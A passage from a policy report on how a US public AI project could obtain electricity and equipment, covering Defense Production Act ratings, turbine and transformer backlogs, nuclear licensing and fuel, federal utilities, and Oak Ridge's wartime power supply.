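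Presidents can declare national emergencies fairly freely, so requiring one is a less strict limit than it sounds. The energy emergency might already cover the power plants for an AI campus, but chips and buildings would be harder to connect to it. A president who wanted ratings for the whole project would probably declare a new emergency over AI.

*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) contains the bill's full text and proposed adding it to the annual defense authorization act. The bill would limit control of the general distribution of any material in the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days, so a government could not ration turbines nationwide throughout a five-year project. The limit doesn't appear to cover rated orders for a single campus. The bill would also remove a phrase that lets the energy materials power in section 101(c) override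 the rest of the DPA, so the new emergency requirement might apply there too.

Title III would get more money and lose its emergency waivers. The DPA's fund could carry over $2 billion from year to year, up from $750 million. Purchases and subsidies above a new $100 million threshold would require notice to Congress but no longer an act of Congress. A member of an interagency committee, instead of the president, would make the findings for those purchases.

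The bill is unlikely to pass in 2026. The House passed its defense authorization act in July, but the Senate had not passed its version by late October. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

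### Comparing the powers

The Defense Production Act's priority power is the only emergency power covered here that could plausibly help one project for years, and it is much stronger for equipment than for electricity.

| Statute | Action allowed | Duration | Fit to a multi-year AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | DOE orders plants to run, temporary connections and delivery of power | As long as the emergency, in renewable periods of up to 90 days if environmental rules conflict | Poor: it can keep a region supplied, but planned demand is not an emergency |
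| Federal Power Act, section 215A | DOE orders measures to protect the grid and critical defense sites | 15 days, renewable | Very poor: it requires an attack or a geomagnetic storm |
| DPA Title I, section 101(a) | The government puts defense contracts first or allocates supplies | As long as the contract, if signed while the DPA is in force | Good for equipment, doubtful for electricity |
| DPA Title I, section 101(c) | The government prioritizes or allocates scarce energy equipment and services | No fixed limit while the DPA is in force | Fair for power plants and grid equipment, none for chips |
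| DPA Title III | The government finances new production | As long as the funding agreement | Fair: it adds supply, but rivals can use it too unless the government reserves the output |

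## Allocating scarce turbines and transformers

Manufacturers' waiting lists for large gas turbines and transformers run for years. A priority rating under the Defense Production Act could move a public AI project to the front. But that would delay other customers, many of them utilities, and many of the factories are abroad.

### Why so few factories can make them

A gas turbine burns fuel and sends the hot gas through rows of blades, which spin a rotor that drives a generator. In the largest machines, the gas is hotter than the blades' melting point, so manufacturers cast the blades from nickel alloys with fine cooling channels. The rotor needs huge pieces of forged steel, which few companies can make. In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, experts at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, named rotor forgings and hot-section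 blades as the main bottlenecks. Four companies make most Western turbine blades and vanes, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*. The aircraft industry, which has its own long backlog, needs the same kinds of parts.

BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 turbine manufacturers, but three of them hold about 66% of world capacity: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan.

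A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned to reduce energy losses. Only one company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes this steel in the United States. Skilled workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, often following a design made for a single site. A factory therefore can't double its output just by buying more machines.

### The order books

Global turbine orders reached 110 GW in late 2025, but factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (2026). ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026) reported that Mitsubishi's American chief expected orders to pass 100 GW again in 2026.

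GE Vernova has the longest list of gas turbine orders and reservations. Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026) put the total at 122 GW in October 2026, up from the 83 GW that GE Vernova reported for the end of 2025. The company aimed to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2025), and 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* (2025). Even at the higher rate, the list would take about five years to clear. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected that by the end of 2026 the company would be sold out through 2030.

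Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of orders at the end of March 2026 and expected 90 to 100 GW by September, including reservations. It expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in 2026, according to EUCI, an energy training company. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy was booked out until fiscal year 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 GW of large turbines in August (Penrod 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). It plans to double its capacity to make them between fiscal years 2024 and 2030, but slots for 2029 and 2030 are already tight.

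Estimates differ on how long a new customer would wait. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie gives lead times of six years, while Siemens Energy says about three. The figures may describe different machines, since Siemens Energy has recently been adding capacity for medium-sized turbines. Some production slots may also open up sooner if developers give up their reservations.

Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. They make up 20% to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity from steam. At that share, a whole plant would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt.

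The shortage may not last. BloombergNEF expects world manufacturing capacity to rise by more than half, to 102 GW a year by 2030, and warns of possible oversupply if demand for power weakens. S&P Global expects an increase of only about 30%. A priority rating would be worth much less in 2031 if BloombergNEF is right.

### Putting 8 GW at the front of the line

Suppose a public project places a rated order for 8 GW of large turbines, for delivery over two years. That would cover the full demand of almost three campuses the size of Microsoft's planned 2.7 GW Fairwater site, but leave no spare units for breakdowns. The gas plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, needs 24 to 30 turbines for 9.2 GW, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by the American Public Power Association (2026), so 8 GW would take about 21 to 26.

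The project would need 4 GW a year. BloombergNEF's forecast implies that the world's factories can now make a little under 68 GW a year, of which the three largest companies' share is about 45 GW. If the makers can't expand in time, every customer behind the public order eventually slips by 8 GW divided by yearly output:

| Who fills the order | Yearly output | Share taken for two years | Eventual delay for later customers |
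|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturers, in proportion to output | 68 GW | 6% | 1.4 months |
| The three largest companies | 45 GW | 9% | 2.1 months |
| GE Vernova alone | 20 GW | 20% | 4.8 months |
| One group of factories making 15 GW, for illustration | 15 GW | 27% | 6.4 months |

The delay builds up gradually. If GE Vernova filled the whole order, a customer due to receive a turbine in month 12 would get it in month 15. Customers due after about month 19 would all wait an extra 4.8 months.

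GE Vernova could also concentrate the delay on fewer customers. If it moved 8 GW of existing orders to the end of its 122 GW list, those buyers would wait about six more years at its current target rate, and everyone else would keep their delivery dates. Under a priority rating, the manufacturer normally decides which unrated customers wait.

The public project would gain far more time than most of its rivals would lose. A new buyer facing a three-year wait could save a year or more on each turbine, while a lab already on the waiting list might lose less than five months, and a lab that already had its turbines would lose nothing. The public project would still have to build the plant, which usually takes two to three years for a combined-cycle design, although much of that work can happen before the turbines arrive.

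Utilities would bear much of the delay. They and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). Data centers are a bigger part of Siemens Energy's business, at 60% of the 14 GW it had sold by August 2025, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Some of the utilities' turbines will serve data centers, but the utilities will also use them to supply homes and hospitals.

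This would make diversion politically risky. The United States had just over 29 GW of gas plants under construction at the start of 2026, according to Renewable Energy Industry (2026). The diverted 8 GW is more than a quarter of that total and more than the 6.8 GW shortfall in PJM's last auction. If the turbines had been meant for PJM, a governor facing a power shortage could blame the AI project. To spare the utilities, the government would have to decide itself which data center developers lose their turbines, and that choice would be harder to defend in court than an ordinary priority rating.

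Buying developers' places in line for turbines might be easier. At $600 per kilowatt, 8 GW of turbines cost $4.8 billion, and paying developers a 50% premium to give up their slots would add $2.4 billion. But the frontier labs can make the same offer without an appropriation from Congress.

### Which factories a US order can reach

GE Vernova builds large turbines in Greenville, South Carolina, where a US rating would be binding. But it is splitting its new capacity between Greenville and France, and the rating would not bind the part of its 20 GW a year made in France. If Greenville made 15 GW of that, the 8 GW order would delay its other customers by 6.4 months, as in the last row of the table.

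Siemens Energy's main factory for large turbines is in Berlin, and it makes blades and vanes at Gibsonton, Florida. Mitsubishi has a factory in Savannah, Georgia, but its main works are at Takasago in western Japan, where it hopes to raise output by 30% by reorganizing production, according to ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернирует производство газовых турбин*. A US rating could bind the American plants, but it couldn't force a German or Japanese factory to ship a turbine or a missing part.

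The government would have to rely on diplomacy and money. Japan and the Pentagon have an arrangement to ask their companies to put each other's defense orders first, but participation is voluntary. The United States is also a valuable customer, providing about 41% of Siemens Energy's orders by value in fiscal 2026, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026). A joint project that included Germany, France and Japan could reach more factories than the United States alone, if each government was willing to delay its own utilities' orders.

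Parts create a similar limit. Most large blade makers are American, so a rating could apply to their orders, but they also make parts for military jet engines, and those orders are often rated already. An AI project with an ordinary rating wouldn't automatically go ahead of a fighter engine. Turbine makers also depend heavily on suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Europe for the largest rotor forgings.

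### Transformers

Each large turbine usually needs a step-up transformer, which raises the generator's voltage to that of the transmission line. The 8 GW order would therefore need at least 21 to 26 step-up transformers, plus others to lower the voltage at the campuses. A turbine delivered early would sit idle without its step-up transformer.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, reported in June 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. A Wood Mackenzie survey for the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 144 weeks for step-up transformers and 128 weeks for other power transformers, whose prices had risen 77% since 2019. These figures are more than a year old, but POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* still describes waits of several years and growing competition for copper and electrical steel.

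Shortages of components can also delay transformers. The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment* reports that GE Vernova is buying Trench, a German maker of high-voltage components that has almost $5 billion of orders, some for the 2030s. That is about three and a half years of work at Trench's current revenue of $1.4 billion a year.

The United States imported about four-fifths of its large transformers in 2019, according to a DOE review published in 2022. It bought roughly 750 that year, so American factories supplied around 150. The step-up transformers for 8 GW of turbines would take about a sixth of that output for one year, or a twelfth for two, if those factories could all make the required sizes. South Korean companies own some of the main factories, including Hyundai's in Alabama and Hyosung's in Tennessee, but a US rating applies to them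 because they operate in the United States. New US factories would increase the production capacity that a rating covers, so they are a better target for federal production funding than another factory in Germany.

### The August 2026 order on foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, which covers large power plants and the high-voltage grid. National Law Review (2026) and POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) identify the declaration as Executive Order 14421, but other accounts use 14420.

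DOE can now block or license purchases of foreign-made equipment, or attach conditions to them. It must first find that the equipment is linked to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses one of the security risks in the order. This could apply to a range of equipment, including large transformers, circuit breakers, generators, batteries and inverters, along with their software and maintenance. Equipment used only for local distribution is exempt. DOE took comments until 9 October on how to define the covered equipment and whether to approve vendors in advance.

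The order could make transformers scarcer. If DOE excluded Chinese suppliers, their customers would turn to factories in South Korea, Mexico, Europe and the United States, and waits there would grow. A broader ban could worsen the shortage much more, given how many transformers the United States imports.

DOE could favor a public project by licensing its transformers quickly and letting a lab's application wait. Refusing the lab outright would be harder to justify if the two had chosen the same model from the same factory, because the order is about security risks, which don't obviously depend on who owns the data center.

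Timing also favors the labs. The order generally doesn't affect transactions made before 26 August 2026, though DOE can act retroactively in some circumstances and set conditions for equipment already in use. A lab that ordered its transformers in 2025 is mostly safe, while a public project that starts buying in 2027 will have to follow whatever rules DOE adopts.

### Substitutes for large turbines

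A lab that loses its place in line for a large turbine can generate power in other ways. Most of the delivery times below are estimates or company claims from 2025, and rising demand has probably lengthened some of them.

| Substitute | Typical size of one unit | Approximate delivery time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and mid-sized industrial turbines | 5–40 MW | One to three years in 2025, but about five years at Kawasaki in 2026 | Lower efficiency |
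| Aeroderivative turbines, based on jet engines | 30–60 MW | One and a half to three years | Competition with aviation for parts |
| Gas engines | 2–20 MW | One to two years | Hundreds of units for a gigawatt if they are small |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW per module | 90 days for 50 MW, according to Bloom Energy | High cost and limited factory output |
| Solar panels with batteries | Any size | About two years to build | Very large amounts of land |
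| Refurbished turbines and converted jet engines | Up to about 50 MW for converted jet engines | Months to two years | Few suitable used machines |

None of these can easily replace 8 GW at once. In 2025, Bloom planned to double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, 8 GW would take four years of its entire output. But a lab may need only a few hundred megawatts to start training while it waits for a larger plant.

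Strazik, at GE Vernova, expected large turbines to be cheaper in the 2030s, despite the short-term demand for aeroderivatives. A lab in a race may not care much about the difference. If a small turbine is 40% efficient and a combined-cycle plant 60%, a 1 GW campus burning gas at $4 per million British thermal units would spend about $100 million a year more on fuel with small turbines, while its chips would cost tens of billions of dollars.

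Buyers can also go to other makers of large turbines. In October 2025, the South Korean company Doosan Enerbility agreed to supply two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company by the end of 2026. The Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). A US rating on GE Vernova's factory wouldn't stop a lab from buying from either company.

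Solar power needs no turbines, but running a campus on it around the clock would take a very large site. If panels average 25% of their capacity, a steady demand of 1 GW would require 4 GW of panels, which would cover about 24,000 acres at six acres per megawatt. The campus would also need roughly 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a long night, and extra capacity or backup generators for cloudy weeks. DOE might try to restrict Chinese batteries and inverters under the August order, but the operator of a campus with no grid connection could argue that the campus isn't part of the bulk-power system.

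## Nuclear licences, reactor fuel and federal utilities

A public AI project that can't get gas turbines could turn to nuclear power, which the federal government controls more closely than any other source of electricity. Companies need a federal licence to build a commercial reactor. The government also owns much of the fuel that some new designs need, lends money to the industry, and runs two utilities that sell nuclear power. But most of this control applies to reactors that won't run until the 2030s.

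### Licences and their deadlines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), allows the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a new reactor can be built and operated, and at most a year to decide whether an old one can keep running. It gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish the new rules.

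The NRC has finished some of these rewrites. New reactors can now rely on general findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues if the design and site stay within set limits, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). Since 3 December 2026, hearings on disputed applications have had fixed schedules and started during the NRC staff's technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The broadest rewrite is late. The order called for proposals by February 2026, but Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported the 553-page proposal only in July.

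The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is already reviewing reactors faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, got a construction permit for a small reactor at Clinch River after 14 months, according to NRC (2026). In November 2026 the NRC approved four reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas on an 18-month schedule, but Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project* reports that the applicants had been talking to the NRC since 2018. They still need an operating licence, Dow hasn't decided whether to build, and the reactors would be ready in the early 2030s. In TechRadar's *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the NRC met its schedule only by postponing critical safety questions.

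A public project could ask the NRC to review its application first. That might delay other applicants, because the NRC is short of experienced staff and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

Using the NRC to block a private lab would be much harder. Such a lab usually buys power from a company that holds the licence, and the NRC would need a safety or security reason to refuse that company. The president has some influence over the commission, and dismissed one of its members in June 2025. But a refusal based on who buys the electricity would be easy to challenge in court, and it wouldn't affect a reactor that already has its licence.

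### Reactors on DOE and military sites

A public project on DOE land might avoid NRC licensing, because DOE can authorize certain reactors itself. The armed forces have similar authority over reactors for military use. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), a second order of May 2025, directed DOE to use every available power to approve privately funded reactors on its sites to supply AI. DOE aims to have the first one running by November 2027. The Army has until 30 September 2028 to start a reactor at a US base.

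Under a 1974 law, the NRC must still license a DOE demonstration reactor if it feeds a utility's grid or if its purpose is to show that the design is suitable for commercial use. A reactor that powers only a government-owned campus would therefore have a better claim to exemption from NRC licensing than one that also supplies a private tenant. This is one of the few legal advantages that public ownership gives a project over a private lab on the same land.

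DOE has moved quickly so far. Four reactors it had authorized reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, between 4 June and 4 July 2026, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). The startup Aalo Atomics brought one of them to criticality about eight months after breaking ground. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counted seven new microreactor designs by late November, including two tested at a federal research center in Nevada.

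These were physics tests that produced little or no useful power. Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* (2026) reports that Aalo plans to run a 10 MW reactor for a data center on its Idaho site in 2027, and later to sell 50 MW plants made of several such units. A 2.7 GW campus would need 270 of the 10 MW reactors, even without spares. Military reactors are smaller still. The Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five vendors in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, but the three units under consideration for Fort Benning, Georgia, would produce 1 MW each.

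DOE's tests also help private labs. The reactor companies paid for their own reactors and want to sell copies to data centers. An NRC rule finished in October 2026 lets them use their DOE test results when they apply for a commercial licence. They still have to meet the usual safety standards and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor.

### AI data centers as defense facilities

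The same order required DOE to begin designating AI data centers at its sites, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate. It also treats the power plants and lines that serve these data centers as defense infrastructure.

The designation comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which deals with grid security, so it doesn't supply a campus with electricity in normal times. The section also excludes equipment owned by the facility's owner, so a government campus that owned its power plant might benefit less from the designation than one that bought power from a utility.

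The designation could help more as evidence. A formal DOE finding that a campus is critical to defense would strengthen the government's argument for a priority rating on the campus's transformers, or for an exception to the grid rules. But DOE can also designate a private lab's data center on a DOE site.

### Fuel that the government owns

Most existing reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, which their owners buy commercially. Many of the new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 5% and 20%. *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* (Nilsen, 2026) describes fuel as the current bottleneck for these reactors. DOE can make HALEU from its own stocks of more highly enriched uranium, so it can decide which companies get fuel first.

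In 2025 DOE conditionally committed HALEU to eight organizations. The first five were Kairos Power, Radiant, TerraPower, Westinghouse and TRISO-X, X-energy's fuel subsidiary. The next three were Antares, Standard Nuclear, and a partnership between Natura Resources and Abilene Christian University. DOE didn't specify in its announcements how many tonnes each would receive.

The order on national security reactors sets aside at least 20 tonnes of HALEU for private projects that DOE authorizes on its sites to power AI and other infrastructure. A reactor owned by the government might not count as a private project. The government could avoid this problem by hiring a company to own the reactor and sell the government its power.

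Twenty tonnes would not run a large campus for long. The yearly fuel requirement is:

tonnes per year = thermal power × days at full power ÷ energy released per tonne

Reactors like X-energy's turn 40% of their heat into electricity and are designed to get about 165 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel. Supplying 1 GW of electricity therefore takes 2.5 GW of heat. At 95% availability, the reactors would use 5.3 tonnes of fuel a year, so 20 tonnes would last just under four years. The same amount would last a 2.7 GW campus about 17 months. These figures exclude the extra fuel needed to fill the reactors at the start.

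New supply of HALEU is small. In 2025 the enrichment company Centrus was making about 0.9 tonnes a year in Ohio, enough for roughly 170 MW of these reactors. Two larger enrichment projects were still waiting for NRC licences in late 2026. The developer of one, at Paducah, expects its licence in early 2027, while the NRC has extended its review of the other, at Oak Ridge, to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

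DOE is also offering nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium from the weapons program. Department of Energy (2026) names five companies in negotiations since 27 May 2026: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. The companies would have to pay for the plants that process the plutonium. Splitting every atom in 20 tonnes would supply 1 GW of electricity for about 20 years, but that would require repeated recycling in plants that don't exist yet.

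A public AI project shouldn't count on reactor fuel made from weapons plutonium. The last attempt to make it ended in 2018, when the first Trump administration abandoned a plant whose expected cost had reached almost $48 billion and whose completion had slipped to the 2040s, according to Investor.bg's *САЩ ще дават плутоний от ядрени оръжия за гориво на нови АЕЦ*. Three Democratic members of Congress also warned that giving the plutonium to companies would increase the risk of nuclear proliferation.

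Control of HALEU is probably the government's best nuclear tool for slowing private labs, because DOE decides how to use the HALEU it owns. If DOE kept the fuel for public reactors, it could delay X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo, all of which have agreements with large technology companies. But the labs' nuclear power for this decade comes from existing and restarted plants, which don't need HALEU.

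### Federal loans and the Westinghouse deal

Federal money has mostly helped reactors that serve private customers. DOE agreed to lend up to $1.52 billion to restart the 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan, whose owner has sold the output to rural cooperatives. In November 2025, DOE lent $1 billion to restart the Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1. Microsoft has a 20-year contract for Crane's output, so the loan helps a company that a public project would have to catch up with.

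The government's largest nuclear plan is its October 2025 agreement with Westinghouse and its owners, Brookfield and the uranium company Cameco. The government agreed to arrange financing and help with permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. Once the government commits to building them, it receives 20% of the cash that Westinghouse pays out beyond the first $17.5 billion. It can also require Westinghouse to sell shares to the public if the company looks likely to be worth at least $30 billion by January 2029.

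These terms give the government a share of Westinghouse's profits but no claim on the electricity. Westinghouse's two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW. At that price $80 billion would buy about 5 GW, and at half that price it would buy about 10 GW. Either amount could supply a very large public campus, but the government would have to reserve the output in a contract when it finances the reactors. Otherwise the utilities that own them could sell the power to a frontier lab.

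### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) already has seven large reactors with a combined capacity of about 8 GW. The federal government owns TVA, and the president appoints its nine directors with the Senate's approval. Trump dismissed several directors in 2025. This increased his influence over TVA but left the board without a quorum for most of that year, so it couldn't make major new decisions.

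TVA, which the federal government owns, sells most of its power through about 150 local utilities and supplies some large factories and federal sites directly. A data center in Memphis, for example, applies to the city's utility, but TVA's board has to approve new loads above 100 MW. In November 2024 the board approved a 150 MW supply for the first Memphis campus of xAI, a frontier lab, on the condition that xAI cut its use when the grid was short of power.

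The TVA Act of 1933 requires TVA to give preference to states, counties, cities and nonprofit cooperatives when it sells power. It also makes sales to industry secondary to supplying homes and farms. A federal AI campus isn't on the preference list, although TVA can sell to federal agencies and has supplied defense sites since the Second World War. The act also lets the government take over TVA property for war purposes, but only in a war or a national emergency declared by Congress, so the emergencies that Trump has declared wouldn't be enough. The government would also have to compensate customers whose contracts it broke.

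TVA has little spare capacity. Demand reached a record of more than 35 GW in January 2025, against roughly 38 GW of capacity, including plants under contract. TVA aims for about a quarter more capacity than the peak it expects in a normal winter, because plants break down and cold spells can be severe. In December 2022 it had to order rolling blackouts for the first time in its history. A 2.7 GW campus would add more than 7% to the record peak.

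If the directors gave the campus a third of TVA's nuclear output, other customers would need replacement power. TVA could buy some and build more gas plants, but those plants need the same scarce turbines. Clinch River would add only about 300 MW, in the early 2030s.

### Bonneville

The Bonneville Power Administration sells power from 31 federal dams in the Northwest and from one reactor, the 1.2 GW Columbia plant in Washington State. Bonneville is part of DOE, so the energy secretary has more direct authority over it than over TVA, but its statutes are stricter. Since 1937 it has had to give public bodies and cooperatives preference over private buyers. Other laws give customers in the Northwest priority over those elsewhere.

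Under a 1980 law, a new facility that increases a utility's demand by 10 MW or more, averaged over a year, is a "new large single load". Bonneville must charge for that load at a rate based on the cost of new power, instead of the lower rate for power from existing dams. The utility can also buy the power elsewhere. The rule covers federal agencies too, so a public AI campus would pay the higher rate. Bonneville may sell to federal agencies but isn't required to.

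Local utilities have already contracted for most of Bonneville's firm supply from 2028 to 2044. Bonneville based those contracts on about 7.25 GW of average output. A 2.7 GW campus would use more than a third of that, and Bonneville's recent forecasts showed the system falling slightly short in dry years. To supply the campus from existing plants, DOE would probably need Congress to change the law over the opposition of the region's senators and utilities.

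Refusing power to private labs would be easier, but it would work only in these two regions. A lab turned away in Tennessee could build in Texas or Ohio.

### What private companies have contracted

The large technology companies have already made deals for many of the reactors that can supply power this decade. The table shows the main deals, with the dates the companies gave when they announced them.

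| Buyer | Source of power | Capacity | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane restart, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2028, later moved up to 2027 |
| Google | Duane Arnold restart, Iowa | 615 MW | Early 2029 |
| Meta | Existing Clinton plant, Illinois | 1,121 MW | June 2027 |
| Meta | Two existing Vistra plants in Ohio | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW from upgrades to these and a third plant | From late 2026, with upgrades through 2034 |
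| Amazon | Existing Susquehanna plant, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | In stages, by 2032 |
| Google | Kairos reactor at Oak Ridge, through TVA | 50 MW | 2030 |
| Meta | Oklo reactors, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW | First phase around 2030 |
| Meta | TerraPower reactors | Up to 2,800 MW | From 2032 |
| Amazon | X-energy reactors, first in Washington State | 320 MW at first | 2030s |

The contracts with existing plants cover about 5.2 GW but, unlike the restarts, add no electricity to the grid. Meta's payments may keep Clinton open, but they also give Meta a claim on electricity that would otherwise have served other customers.

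The small reactor deals are much less certain. TechRadar reports that Amazon has committed to buy 5 GW from X-energy, while Centrum.cz's *AI má obrovský hlad po elektřině. Řešením mají být malé jaderné reaktory* (2026) says the two companies are working on the possibility of more than 5 GW by 2039. The second account is safer because no small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States.

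### Which reactors can run before 2030

Even if Crane, Duane Arnold and Palisades all met their dates, they would together supply 2.25 GW, less than Microsoft's planned 2.7 GW Fairwater campus would need. The test and military reactors due by 2029 would add perhaps a few dozen megawatts. TerraPower hopes to finish its first plant, a 345 MW unit in Wyoming, around 2030, but first-of-a-kind reactors are usually late.

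Faster licensing can't bring new reactors into service much sooner. Suppose a public project applied in January 2027 for two large Westinghouse reactors. Under the 18-month limit on NRC review, it would have its licence by July 2028. The Vogtle reactors each took about ten years to build. If the new ones took only five, they would start in mid-2033. Even if the NRC approved them on the day of the application, they would start in 2032.

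Federal support also doesn't guarantee a grid connection. Oklo has a reactor in DOE's test program and is negotiating for plutonium. Even so, in September 2026 FERC refused to put Oklo's 750 MW mixed-technology project in Virginia back into PJM's current study. Oklo had said that missing the study would mean a delay of at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

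If one project gains a decisive lead by 2029, control over new reactors will have contributed almost nothing to that lead. The government would have to use reactors that already run, above all TVA's, and take their output from existing customers. If the contest is still open in 2035, DOE's current decisions about HALEU and Westinghouse's output could matter a great deal, because campuses may by then need 10 GW or more. To get that power, a public project would have to contract for it before 2030, possibly before knowing whether it will need it.

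## How the US powered the Manhattan Project and its successor plants

New reactors can't supply a public AI project before the 2030s, but the federal government has already found large amounts of power for a national project. From 1943 it supplied power to the plants that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, about 0.3 GW during the war and about 6 GW by the mid-1950s.

### Why enrichment took so much electricity

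Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that the first enriched-uranium bomb needed. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to use their mass difference of about 1% to separate them.

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium isotopes with magnets in machines called calutrons. These fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The radius of the path depends on the square root of the mass, so it differed by only 0.6%. In a beam with a radius of 1.2 meters, the two isotopes landed about 1.5 centimeters apart. The magnets, high-voltage equipment and vacuum pumps needed power. Most of the uranium missed the collectors, so workers had to recover it and run it through again.

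The K-25 plant, also at Oak Ridge, pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster. The most that one barrier can increase the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 depends on the masses of the two molecules:

√(352 ÷ 349) = 1.0043

Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 requires raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,260-fold. That would take almost 1,700 stages in a row even if every barrier worked perfectly. K-25 had nearly 3,000, and compressors pushed the gas through each one. Like an AI campus, the plant needed power day and night.

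### Supplying Oak Ridge

The supply of electricity largely determined where these plants were built. The Manhattan District, the Army organization in charge, wanted a site with 100 to 150 MW available. According to the District's own history, it chose the Tennessee Valley Authority's region mainly because of the power supply.

The estimate was much too low. Demand peaked at 298 MW in August 1945. A few months earlier, planners had expected it to reach 455 MW by January 1946. The plans for a 310 MW system allotted 200 MW to Y-12, 80 MW to K-25, 23 MW to the town and 7 MW to two smaller plants.

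TVA could connect the site quickly because it already had dams and high-voltage lines nearby. It built the first connection, which was 3.6 miles long, in about four months in 1943, for a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. A 14-mile line from Fort Loudoun Dam took just over five months in 1944. That summer the Army decided to build another enrichment plant, which would take steam from K-25's power station. This would reduce the station's electricity output, so TVA built another line in about four months to make up for the loss.

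K-25 had its own power station partly because its process needed electricity at variable frequencies. Contractors began preparing the site in June 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* describes 14 turbine generators rated at 238 MW in total, the first in service by 15 April 1944. Today, a new buyer of a large gas turbine would wait much longer than ten months for delivery alone.

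TVA was also expanding for other customers. It had been building dams quickly to supply the aluminum industry, and finished one in just over 12 months. Between November 1942 and August 1945, its capacity grew from 1,493 MW to 2,507 MW. The increase was more than three times Oak Ridge's peak demand.

### The one-seventh claim

According to popular accounts, Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all US electricity. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* quotes this figure on a sign for visitors. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Cameron Reed traced it to the 1987 memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the Manhattan District. A Department of Energy history later repeated it.

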